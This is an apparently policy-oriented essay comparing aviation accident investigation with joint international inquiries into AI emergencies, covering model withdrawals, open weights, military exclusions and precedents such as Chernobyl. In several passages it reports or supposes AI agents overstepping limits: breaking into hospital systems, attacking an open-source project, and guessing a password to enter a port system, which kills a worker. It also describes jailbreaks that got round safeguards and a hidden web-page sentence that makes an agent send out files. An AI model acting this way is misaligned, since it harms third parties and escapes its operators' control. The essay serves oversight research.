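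Deployers add further differences by writing standing instructions for the model and connecting it to tools such as email, a payment system or a hospital's ordering software. An airline needs approval to make a comparable change to an aircraft, but companies connect AI agents to new tools every day without seeking approval.

All this makes an inquiry slower, but one may still be possible if the developer and the deployer keep records of each version and set-up. Companies could keep these records without giving up anything they want to sell.

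### A failure without an approved design

No AI developer has a type certificate for its models. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, investigators can't look up what a regulator had approved it to do, so they can't easily tell a fault in the design from misuse of a sound one. The EU presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which brings extra duties for the developer. But the threshold measures only the amount of computing, and exceeding it doesn't mean anyone has approved the design.

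The United States has moved closer to approving AI models before release. By its own terms, a presidential order of 2 June 2026 created no licensing requirement. But later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and it released the model widely only after officials agreed in July. The Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system in all but name. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the government had still not published the framework, and that it was unclear whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. Without access to the framework, a foreign investigator cannot check whether a model met its standard.

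This system could also repeat the FAA's problem. The Commerce Department ordered the June withdrawal, and its testing centre has since judged Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If those safeguards failed in a hospital abroad, the department would have its own judgment to defend. The American representative in a joint investigation should therefore come from another body, just as air crash investigators come from the NTSB rather than the FAA.

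Developers' own documents could partly replace a certificate. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, and investigators could compare an agent's conduct with those. A company that writes its own standard can make it vague, or change it after an accident, so states would need dated copies. Anthropic is also drafting a scale with other companies for rating "jailbreaks", techniques that get round a model's safeguards. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A shared scale would help states agree on how serious a failure was, but not on what a model should have done.

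Unreleased models are even harder to investigate jointly. Aviation regulators issue special permits for prototypes, so at least one government knows that the aircraft exists. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was internal to OpenAI, and foreign governments had no way of knowing about it. Kierans and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies could use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without regulators knowing. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use for the same reason.

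### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The closest any government has come to grounding a frontier model was the US directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that arrived on 12 June, three days after the release, and barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

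Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked this technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, while keeping the right to reverse its decision. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

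A hosted model can be easier to take out of service than an airliner. The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months, and airlines had to cancel flights. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and its users could switch to an older model.

But the decision was much less open than the one in 2019. China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX on their own judgment before the United States did. In June 2026, one government's order cut off users everywhere, and Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the problem. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. Other states can still keep a model out of their own territory. After Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI cut off Italian users for about four weeks.

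The withdrawal may also have removed little danger. Anthropic tested eight other models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Grounding the 737 MAX took MCAS out of service because no Airbus contained it, but rival AI models can have the same dangerous ability, and perhaps the same flaw if their developers trained them in similar ways. A joint investigation would therefore have to test competitors' models before it recommended withdrawing any one model.

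A bill in Congress would give such orders a firmer legal basis. Two members introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a large company to shut down a model after a serious incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, which investigators would need for a rerun. It could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying. But the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not have applied to the breach that prompted it.

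Frequent withdrawals could also make later ones less effective. After the June order, the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model without "the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers abroad to use open-weight models, Lawfare reported. If customers follow Palantir's advice, no government will be able to switch off the models they use.

### Weights that nobody can recall

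Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards with further training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the developer can't recall the weights. AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted in Tech Policy Press, says that published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so an American ban would mainly affect law-abiding Americans. The same article argues that governments should still look for ways to restrict dangerous open-weight models.

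Developers make many altered versions of these models. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen series, said in April 2025 that developers had already made more than 100,000 models from it. This makes it harder to link AI incidents by comparing them, as investigators did with the two 737 MAX crashes. Suppose a fault makes an agent attack an outsider once in a million runs. If customers run one hosted version ten million times, investigators can expect about ten attacks by the same model. If those runs are split equally among 1,000 altered versions with the same fault, each version would average 0.01 attacks. There would still be about ten attacks in total, but probably by ten different versions, and investigators would first have to show that the versions were related.

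Investigators who obtain an altered model's weights may be able to identify the original, because an altered model usually stays numerically close to its parent. Any state can then download the original and rerun it without asking a company or a foreign government. A Kenyan laboratory could test a Chinese open-weight model more freely than METR could test OpenAI's. But it wouldn't have the training records or any record of what the person who altered the model had done.

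Applying the lesson is much harder, because users can ignore the safer version a developer publishes. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. For example, websites that host models could remove a dangerous one, and cloud companies could refuse to run it. That would stop careless users and some criminals, but not someone who already had a copy and a few suitable computers.

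American law may not go even that far. The White House framework leaves out open models, including advanced Chinese ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that court rulings have left the federal government only limited legal means to regulate them. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover companies that sell access to a model, but not a person who runs a copy at home.

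How much the lack of a few manufacturers and standard designs would matter therefore depends on what kind of model caused the emergency:

| What caused the emergency | Who has the design data? | Can a fix reach every copy? | Gap compared with aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | The developer | Yes, often within days | Small |
| A hosted model with a deployer's own tools and instructions | The developer and the deployer | Only if other deployers with a similar set-up also act | Moderate |
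| An internal model | The developer, which may be the only one to know the model exists | Yes, if the developer finds every copy | Moderate |
| An open-weight model, unaltered | Anyone has the weights, but only the developer has the training records | No | Large |
| An altered open-weight model with an unknown operator | Possibly nobody whom investigators can identify | No | Very large |

For open-weight models, a joint investigation might do better to focus its recommendations on protecting possible victims. If an altered model got into three hospitals through the same flaw in their ordering software, the investigators could ask the supplier to fix the flaw. Other hospitals could install the fix within days, which would protect them from every version of the model that relied on that flaw.

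## Military and state aircraft are excluded, but AI models serve both sides

Aircraft manufacturers and AI developers both sell to armed forces. Boeing bases the US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft on its 737 airliner, and OpenAI supplies the Pentagon with a version of ChatGPT. The Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, so Annex 13 applies when a 737 airliner crashes but not when a P-8 does. Governments would almost certainly want a similar exclusion before they agreed to investigate AI emergencies together. That exclusion would be harder to apply, because a hospital and an army can use the same AI model at the same time.

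### Article 3, clause by clause

The exclusion is in Article 3 of the Convention, which appears in the United Nations Treaty Series (1948). It has four parts:

- (a) The Convention applies to civil aircraft and not to state aircraft.
- (b) Aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" count as state aircraft.
- (c) A state aircraft may not fly over another state, or land there, without permission.
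- (d) States that make rules for their own state aircraft must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft.

Under part (a), states don't have to follow Annex 13 after a state aircraft crashes, though they can choose to. Part (b) classifies an aircraft by how people are using it. ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994) explains that ownership, registration and markings matter only as evidence of use. It cites the chairman of the committee that drafted the article, who wrote in 1949 that the test was whether an aircraft was "at a particular time, actually used" in one of the three services. An airline's civil jet can therefore become a state aircraft while an army charters it to move troops.

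ICAO's staff listed eleven things to consider in doubtful cases, including the cargo, the passengers, the crew, who controls the flight, and whether it is secret. Most lawyers think an aircraft doing other government work, such as carrying post or fighting fires, is still civil.

### Why the drafters left military aircraft out

No official record explains why the drafters chose this wording, but they met in November 1944, during the Second World War, and military secrecy was probably one motive. Without the exclusion, Article 26 could have given a foreign government the right to send observers to the crash of a secret bomber. The exclusion let governments accept foreigners at the scene of an airliner crash without promising anything about their air forces.

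Earlier attempts to define a military aircraft had also failed. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force after the First World War, so the Allies had to distinguish military aircraft from civil ones. Their experts said this was impossible, but the Allies insisted, and in 1922 the experts produced nine rules based on features such as engine size, speed and load. Many civil aircraft soon had these features, and the Allies abandoned the rules. A technical definition of a military AI model would probably fail sooner, since an army may use the same model as civilians.

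Under a test based on use, states can disagree about whether an aircraft is civil or state. In October 1985 American aircraft forced an EgyptAir airliner to land in Sicily because it was carrying people suspected of links to a cruise ship hijacking. The pilot thought he was flying a civil charter. The United States called it a state aircraft, citing the armed military personnel on board and the secrecy of the flight. Four months later, Israeli fighters forced down a Libyan airliner carrying Syrian officials. Israel also argued that the airliner was a state aircraft, but ICAO's Council condemned Israel.

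In both cases, the government that had intercepted the aircraft gave it the status that made the interception easier to defend. Other governments could at least check the passengers, the registration and the flight plan. According to SKYbrary's *State Aircraft*, Europe's air traffic organisation, EUROCONTROL, has since reduced the doubt for its own purposes by treating every aircraft on a military register as a state aircraft.

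### The Washington collision of January 2025

An accident can also involve both civil and military aircraft. On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an airliner about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

Under American law, the NTSB investigates any accident in the United States that involves both civil and military aircraft. The US Air Force's *Participation in Military or Civil Aircraft or Space Safety Investigations* (2019) describes how this works. The NTSB has first claim on the evidence. The armed service can join as a party and supply experts, but it takes no part in deciding the cause. It may also run its own safety inquiry, in which it can promise witnesses confidentiality. The officers helping the NTSB are not allowed to see what those witnesses say. If evidence is classified, the two sides decide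 whether it is central to the accident and restrict it to people with security clearance.

The Army supplied a great deal of evidence. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) drew on the helicopter's voice recorder, its maintenance records and the public testimony of an Army instructor pilot. The recorder showed that the controller told the helicopter to "pass behind" the airliner 17 seconds before the collision, but a crew member's 0.8-second press of a microphone switch blocked those words. The Army was also a party to a three-day hearing that took more than 32 hours of testimony, according to the Oregon news site KTVZ.

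The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) put most of the blame on the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to the approach to a runway and failed to act on warnings. It also named the Army as a cause. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be, and the helicopter was above the route's maximum height. The Army had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know that its crews often flew too high. Of the 50 new recommendations, 33 went to the FAA and eight to the Army.

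To keep sensitive missions secret, military aircraft may switch off the equipment that broadcasts their position. The NTSB examined even this practice. It found that the practice had not contributed to the collision, but criticised Army procedures that kept crews from switching the equipment on during ordinary flights.

The case is good evidence that a civil body can investigate an armed force and publish unwelcome findings. However, the helicopter was on a routine evaluation flight, and the investigators and the Army both answered to Congress. No treaty would have obliged a foreign army to hand over the same evidence.

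### How allies investigate military crashes

Armed forces do cooperate across borders after crashes that Annex 13 doesn't cover. NATO's *Safety Investigation and Reporting of Accidents/Incidents Involving Military Aircraft, Missiles, and/or UAVs* (2013), better known as STANAG 3531, set procedures for accidents involving the people, equipment or property of two or more nations. The US Army's *Army Regulation 385–42* (1980) implemented an earlier version, and a newer edition has since replaced the 2013 one.

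The US Naval Safety Command's paper *Safety Investigations with Foreign Partners* describes two additions to the rules in Annex 13. A nation can ask to run its own independent investigation, and senior safety officials from each nation form a committee that deals with disagreements. The United States values the option of a separate investigation because Pentagon guidance forbids sharing privileged safety information with other countries without very strict agreements.

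The paper is frank about how this has worked for American crashes abroad:

- **Nepal, 2015.** Nepal is not in NATO, but its army chose to follow the standard. It guarded the wreckage and led a joint board that worked without serious disagreement.
- **Norway, 2022.** The Norwegian safety authority treated the standard as a suggestion. At first it kept the Americans away from the site and the flight recorder, and it accidentally recorded over part of a video from the crew's camera. The Americans eventually got access.
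- **Australia, 2023.** A coroner took control of the site and had not heard of the agreement on visiting forces. After several days the federal government intervened, citing a law from 1963, and the Australian military let the Americans investigate independently.

Leaving military aircraft out of the Chicago Convention has therefore not prevented allies from helping one another. But the smoothest of the three inquiries took place in a country outside the alliance, and the most difficult was in Norway, a founding member. The Navy paper concludes that each investigation got going only after the people involved had built relationships, and it advises commanders to plan for a crash before an exercise begins. Allies who wanted to investigate AI emergencies together would also need to plan in advance, because logs can disappear faster than wreckage.

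### The exclusions in AI law

Governments have already written similar exclusions into AI law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but the treaty does not provide for joint investigations. Article 74(11) of the EU's AI Act lets national regulators and the European Commission propose them for high-risk AI systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states. These investigations are meant to promote compliance with the Act, not to find the cause of one emergency. The exclusions in both laws still suggest what governments would ask for.

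| | Chicago Convention, Article 3 | EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3(2) and 3(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is left out | Aircraft used in military, customs and police services | AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | National defence, and any activity that protects national security if the state so chooses |
| Police use | Left out | Covered | Covered, unless national security is involved |
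| Something that serves both sides | Depends on its use at the time | The developer's duties remain, but military use is outside the Act | Article 3 has no rule for this |

Because the EU's version includes the word "exclusively", a developer can't escape the Act by also selling its civil product to an army. The exclusion also refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It is less clear whether a developer would have to report an incident that happened while an army was using its model.

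The Council of Europe's treaty gives governments more freedom. A state must still respect international law when it protects its national security, but it largely decides for itself which activities count as doing so. A joint investigation could not rely on such a clause, because the government under suspicion would be interpreting it.

### One model, two kinds of customer

In July 2025 the Pentagon selected Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it use AI in national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By September 2026 it had opened versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Commercial models also run on classified networks. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified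 AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that soldiers were using ChatGPT and Grok in Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system.

The Pentagon had previously used Claude for classified work. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. A judge ruled against the Pentagon in August. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court sided with the Pentagon in a separate case a month later. By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models.

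Civil and military use can overlap even for one person. An official with access to the Pentagon's own AI platform told Vincent that they also paid for Claude at home, and that work it did in 20 minutes would take four hours on government systems. If that official's agent broke into a hospital's computers one evening, lawyers could argue for months about whether it had been in military use.

The Chicago Convention's test for whether an aircraft is civil or state works because an aircraft makes one flight at a time. A hosted model may be answering a million civil and military users at once, so its weights can't be classed as either. Investigators could instead apply the test to a single run by asking who gave the agent its instructions and who could have stopped it. That would settle the status of most events, but an inquiry into a civil failure could still expose a military weakness in the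 same model.

If investigators discovered that a certain sentence, hidden in a web page, made a hospital's AI agent send out the hospital's files, the same sentence might work on an army's copy of the model. The Pentagon's versions are tuned for government use, but tuning may not remove such a fault. A defect in the Boeing 737's rudder could also affect the P-8, a military aircraft based on the 737, but an enemy couldn't trigger that defect by publishing text online, as it might with the AI fault. Governments would therefore have a legitimate reason to delay a report until their armed forces had fixed the fault, and they could use the same reason as an excuse to delay other reports.

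A government could also close an inquiry by reclassifying the event. If a private contractor with some military customers operated the agent, officials might announce after a break-in that the agent had been on defence business, and foreign investigators would have no flight plan or passenger list to check that claim against. Sometimes the operator is itself a state body, as the UK AI Security Institute was when Claude Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project during a test the institute was running. That test would probably count as civil under the Chicago Convention's wording, because it involved no military, customs or police service. But a less open government could easily have called a hacking exercise a matter of national security.

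### Whether to have an exclusion at all

The case against excluding military AI is that the gravest emergencies could involve it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may use models with fewer safeguards, connect them to weapons, or direct them to break into other countries' networks. An agreement with this exclusion would cover a billing agent but leave out systems that could do far more harm. It would also give governments an incentive to assign risky work to their armies.

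The case for an exclusion is that no major power would sign an agreement without one. The Pentagon would not let Anthropic rule out two uses of Claude, so it seems very unlikely to let Chinese investigators read a military agent's transcripts. China would presumably be no more open to foreign investigators. All three laws in the table exclude defence, although the governments that wrote them had very different aims.

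The second argument seems right about what governments will do, but the first is still a good reason to keep the exclusion narrow. Excluding secret operations gives up little cooperation, because a government that would hide an operation from investigators would also break a treaty that required it to let them in. Governments might well have cooperated on ordinary military work, such as ordering food or repairing trucks, so excluding that work gives up much more.

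### Three compromises and one invented accident

Suppose the Dutch navy uses a French company's model as an agent to track spare parts, and several hundred shipping companies use the same model. When a container gets stuck in the port of Dakar, in Senegal, the navy's agent guesses a password, enters the port's scheduling system and moves the container to the front of the queue. A crane starts unexpectedly and kills a dock worker.

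**An agreement could classify a run by its use at the time.** The agent was working for a navy, so its transcripts and instructions would be outside the agreement, but the port would still be covered. Similarly, when a military helicopter hits an airliner, Annex 13 still applies to the loss of the airliner because it is a civil aircraft. Senegal could therefore open a joint investigation into the accident, use the port's logs and ask France to help rerun the commercial model. Investigators might well find the fault without the navy's records, though they would have to guess at the agent's instructions.

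This compromise needs a safeguard against governments reclassifying civilian agents as military after an accident. Before any accident, the Dutch government could deposit abroad a fingerprint of each of its military AI accounts, made the same way as the fingerprints that protect logs. The fingerprints would not reveal the accounts' names. If the government later claimed that an agent was military, it would have to reveal that account's details and show that they matched a deposited fingerprint. A contractor's agent reclassified after the accident would fail this check. A government could still cheat by depositing fingerprints for many civilian companies' accounts in advance, so states would have to agree on a maximum number.

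States could require notification without investigation. The Netherlands would have to tell Senegal within a day or two that the agent was Dutch, whether it had stopped, and which other networks it had entered. It would also have to warn the French developer, which could alert the shipping companies before the same thing happened in another port. Article 3(d) is a partial precedent because it requires states to consider the safety of civil aircraft without opening their military aircraft to inspection. Senegal would have to take the Dutch account on trust, and the dock worker's family might reasonably want more. But the navy would reveal almost nothing sensitive by disclosing that it was looking for spare parts.

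**States could leave military cases to allies.** If the accident had happened in Norway instead of Senegal, the Dutch and Norwegian governments could have let Norwegian investigators with security clearance read the transcripts, and a committee of senior officials could have dealt with any disputes. Allies could write such an arrangement now, without waiting for China or anyone else. But an agent on the internet can do harm in any country, and most countries are not allies of the one that sent it. Senegal, which is not in NATO, could only ask the Dutch to follow the allied procedure voluntarily, as Nepal's army did.

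The three compromises work better together. A rule on use would settle who has a right to the evidence, notification would protect other users in the meantime, and an arrangement among allies would let at least some outsiders check a military's account of what happened.

Suppose the agent had been planting a backdoor in the port's network for an intelligence service. No government would notify Senegal, and investigators might not be able to tell from the port's logs which country was responsible. Senegal's best protection would be a crane that cannot move until someone on the dock has confirmed that the area is clear, the same protection it would want against any intruder.

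## Investigations that lacked wreckage, a known place or willing states

An AI emergency could lack several things that air crash investigators rely on, such as wreckage, a known location and cooperative states. Some investigations in other fields have already faced this problem. American officials investigated a cyberattack that left no wreckage. Nuclear experts based their first explanation of the Chernobyl disaster on an account from the Soviet government, and scientists looked for the origin of COVID-19 without records that China withheld.

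### Thirty years of proposals for a cyber crash investigator

Computer scientists wanted their own version of the NTSB long before AI agents could break into computer systems. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) traced the idea to a 1991 report by the US National Research Council. *The Major Cyberincident Investigations Board* (Bellovin, 2012) argued that computer systems kept failing in the same ways partly because nobody published detailed investigations of the failures.

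In a later set of slides, *A Cyber NTSB*, Bellovin contrasts a 2008 air crash with the 2017 theft of about 150 million people's data from the credit agency Equifax. Investigators of the crash traced a chain of causes that included a failed relay, a mechanic's wrong diagnosis, a phone call to the copilot and an unused checklist. In the Equifax case, outsiders didn't even know when the attackers first got in.

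Knake and colleagues brought together more than 70 experts in 2021 to discuss a "Cyber NTSB". Their paper and Bellovin's slides identify these main differences from aviation:

- A cyberattack usually leaves no crash site, so nobody else may hear of it unless the victim reports it.
- Most attacks don't endanger lives, so companies may put other business ahead of security.
- Governments regulate aviation heavily and most of the computer industry lightly.
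- Attackers hide, delete evidence and read published reports to improve their methods.
- Victims fear lawsuits and often hire investigators through law firms to keep the findings confidential.
- One attack can hit far more organisations than a crash does. In the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, hackers broke into about nine US federal agencies and a hundred companies.
- Data centres differ from one another much more than aircraft of the same model.

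The industry probably knows less about why major breaches happen than some participants thought. One of them shared a peer-reviewed paper on the causes of five breaches, but another participant, who had been an expert witness in lawsuits over one of the five, said the paper was wrong and the facts had never become public. If so, even specialists can't learn what happened in a famous case.

Knake and colleagues thought a cyber investigator could still be useful against clever adversaries, but would probably need subpoena power, the legal power to demand documents and testimony. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order in May 2021, did not have that power. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security, and its members came from government and industry.

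### A stolen key that nobody could trace

In May and June 2023 hackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. Microsoft and American agencies linked the hackers to China, which rejected the accusation. The victims used Exchange Online, an email service that Microsoft runs on its own computers.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the hackers had obtained a secret key of the kind Microsoft uses to sign the digital passes it issues when users log in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and had meant to retire it in March 2021. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the hackers use it to forge passes to almost any Exchange Online account in the world.

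The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert. Few other victims had bought these logs, and Microsoft couldn't supply them afterwards because it had never collected them for those customers. Microsoft normally kept its standard logs for 30 days, so the attack may have begun before 15 May, the published date.

The board spent about seven months on the case and interviewed 20 organisations. Microsoft cooperated fully, but neither it nor the board could establish how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The company investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and an attack with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked into a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails, although it had never found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft admitted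 the mistake to the board in November but did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

The board could still make useful recommendations, because it asked other cloud companies how they protected their keys and found controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had stopped replacing this type of key in 2021, after replacing them manually contributed to a major outage, and it had no alert for keys that were too old. Regular replacement would have made a 2016 key useless in 2023, however the hackers had obtained it. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. It also recommended that cloud companies provide basic logs at no extra charge.

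The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, couldn't forge a pass without the stolen key, but it made progress by reproducing what the hackers did next. It found that the hackers could not have read the emails without leaving entries in the detailed log, so anyone with that log could detect a similar attack. Investigators of an AI emergency could similarly reproduce part of an incident if they had the middle of a transcript but not its beginning.

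Not knowing how the hackers got the key was still a serious gap. The board could not rule out that they had taken other keys, and Microsoft could not be sure it had closed the hole they used.

The report was widely believed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), an account by a board member, credits Microsoft with significant work on its security in response. *On the Cyber Safety Review Board*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, calls the report well researched but criticises the board for lacking subpoena power and being unwilling to generalise to the whole industry. The second criticism seems harsh, since the board addressed several recommendations to every cloud company.

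Microsoft's cooperation is consistent with Knake and colleagues' view of subpoenas. They expected companies to cooperate in high-profile cases and thought that less prominent ones would be the problem. Microsoft also sells a great deal of software to the US government, and few companies would want to be seen refusing to help a customer of that size.

This was a national inquiry, although the victims included four foreign government bodies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave the board evidence but had no right to take part. Microsoft's advice at first led the centre to suspect that the hackers were stealing passes from phones and other devices, so it spent two days collecting as many of those devices as it could, which turned out to be pointless. The British victims didn't have the detailed logs either, so the centre couldn't check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.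 Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, so a Kenyan agency that needed records from an American AI developer would probably do no better.

### An empty board and two bills

In January 2025, in the first week of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of its advisory boards. These included the Cyber Safety Review Board and a separate board on AI safety and security, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). In its memo, the department cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The Cyber Safety Review Board was halfway through an investigation into Chinese hacking. Other states can ask to take over an air crash inquiry that one state abandons, but no other government had a similar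 claim to this investigation.

Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, urged the administration to keep and improve the board's structure. The board was still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft's email service, American air traffic, JPMorgan Chase and a classified network at the National Security Agency all suffered failures within six days. Officials had not linked any of the failures to hackers. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reported that the affected organisations had largely been left to investigate themselves. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, thought their explanations might be accurate but were self-serving, and wanted an independent body to check them.

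Members of Congress have proposed two replacements. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Two months later, a bipartisan bill proposed a board to review both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A president could not abolish a board set up by law as easily as one set up by executive order, though a hostile administration could still leave its seats vacant.

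### Two explanations of Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months, and radioactive material spread across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident on 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the radiation.

Unlike the Microsoft investigators, the Soviet authorities knew where and when the accident had happened, and they had debris and recordings from the plant's instruments. Reactor physics was also a mature science. But foreign experts could not examine the evidence for themselves. They depended on a Soviet delegation, which presented its findings in Vienna that August at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear organisation. Valery Legasov, who led the delegation, spoke for about five hours, and many Western experts praised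 the Soviet Union's candour.

The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) published its conclusions a month later in *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*, known as INSAG-1. The operators had been running a safety test at very low power. INSAG-1 attributed the accident mainly to their errors and rule violations, which included disabling safety systems. It also identified design weaknesses, such as the reactor's tendency to gain power when its cooling water turned to steam.

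The Soviet account had left out a fault in the emergency shutdown system. When an operator pressed the shutdown button, rods moved down into the reactor to absorb neutrons and stop the reaction. But each rod had a graphite section below its absorbing part. If the rods had been pulled almost all the way out, the graphite entered the lower part of the reactor first and pushed out water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. The shutdown system could therefore increase power in the lower part of the reactor for the first few seconds.

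Soviet engineers had discovered this in 1983 while starting up a similar reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania. The chief designer told other plants that changes would follow, but they had not been made by the time of the accident. At Chernobyl the operators had pulled out nearly all the rods to keep the reactor running at low power, and the power surged when they pressed the button.

In 1991 two groups of Soviet experts, one working for the nuclear safety regulator, produced much franker reports. INSAG used these reports to revise its conclusions in *The Chernobyl Accident: Updating of INSAG-1* (1992), known as INSAG-7.

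| | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis | Operators' errors and violations | The reactor's design, with the operators' actions still a major factor |
| Running below 700 megawatts of heat | Forbidden | Not forbidden at the time, though it should have been |
| Shutdown rods | No account of the fault | Probably decisive in the final surge |
| Too few rods left in the reactor | A grave violation | Still a violation, but nobody had made clear to the operators how dangerous it was |
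| Safety culture | Poor at the plant | Poor throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, including its designers and regulators |

INSAG-7 still left it uncertain what had started the surge, and it still criticized the operators' actions. But a government that read only INSAG-1 would have concluded that Soviet operators needed better discipline. Reading INSAG-7 would also have led it to ask what its own reactor designers knew and had not told anyone.

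Most of the new evidence was information that the Soviet nuclear industry had held since before the accident. Inspecting the ruins would not have shown foreign experts that engineers had reported the fault in 1983. Meanwhile, a Soviet court had sentenced the plant's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer to ten years each, which made an honest account of the design even more awkward for the state.

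The Soviet Union modified the rods in its other reactors of this type while the public explanation still focused on the operators. Since no other country had built such a reactor, the secrecy probably put few people abroad at extra risk. A government that secretly repaired its own copies of a widely used AI model would leave many more people at risk.

In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, states adopted one convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and another on sending help. Neither gives foreign experts a right to investigate.

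### The search for the origin of COVID-19

The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. Scientists had good methods for comparing virus genomes and tracing early cases, but nobody knew where or when the first person had caught the virus. Many early patients had links to the Huanan seafood market, which sold live wild animals. The authorities closed and disinfected the market on 1 January 2020, and most of the animals were gone before anyone could test them.

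The World Health Organization (WHO) could send investigators to study the origin of COVID-19 only with China's agreement. In January and February 2021, 17 international experts worked in Wuhan with 17 Chinese experts. The joint team assessed four possible routes by which the virus could have reached people. It rated infection through an intermediate animal the most likely and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Chinese researchers had tested more than 80,000 samples from animals around the country without finding the virus, so the team had no infected animal to support its leading theory.

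Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said they had asked for the raw data on 174 early patients but received only a summary. The raw data would have shown, for example, what each patient was asked about their movements. The team spent only a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied related bat viruses, and had no mandate to audit it.

The two groups also had to agree on a text. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international side, later told Danish television that Chinese colleagues had accepted a discussion of the laboratory theory only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. Annex 13 avoids this problem by letting the lead state write the report and letting the others attach their technical disagreements.

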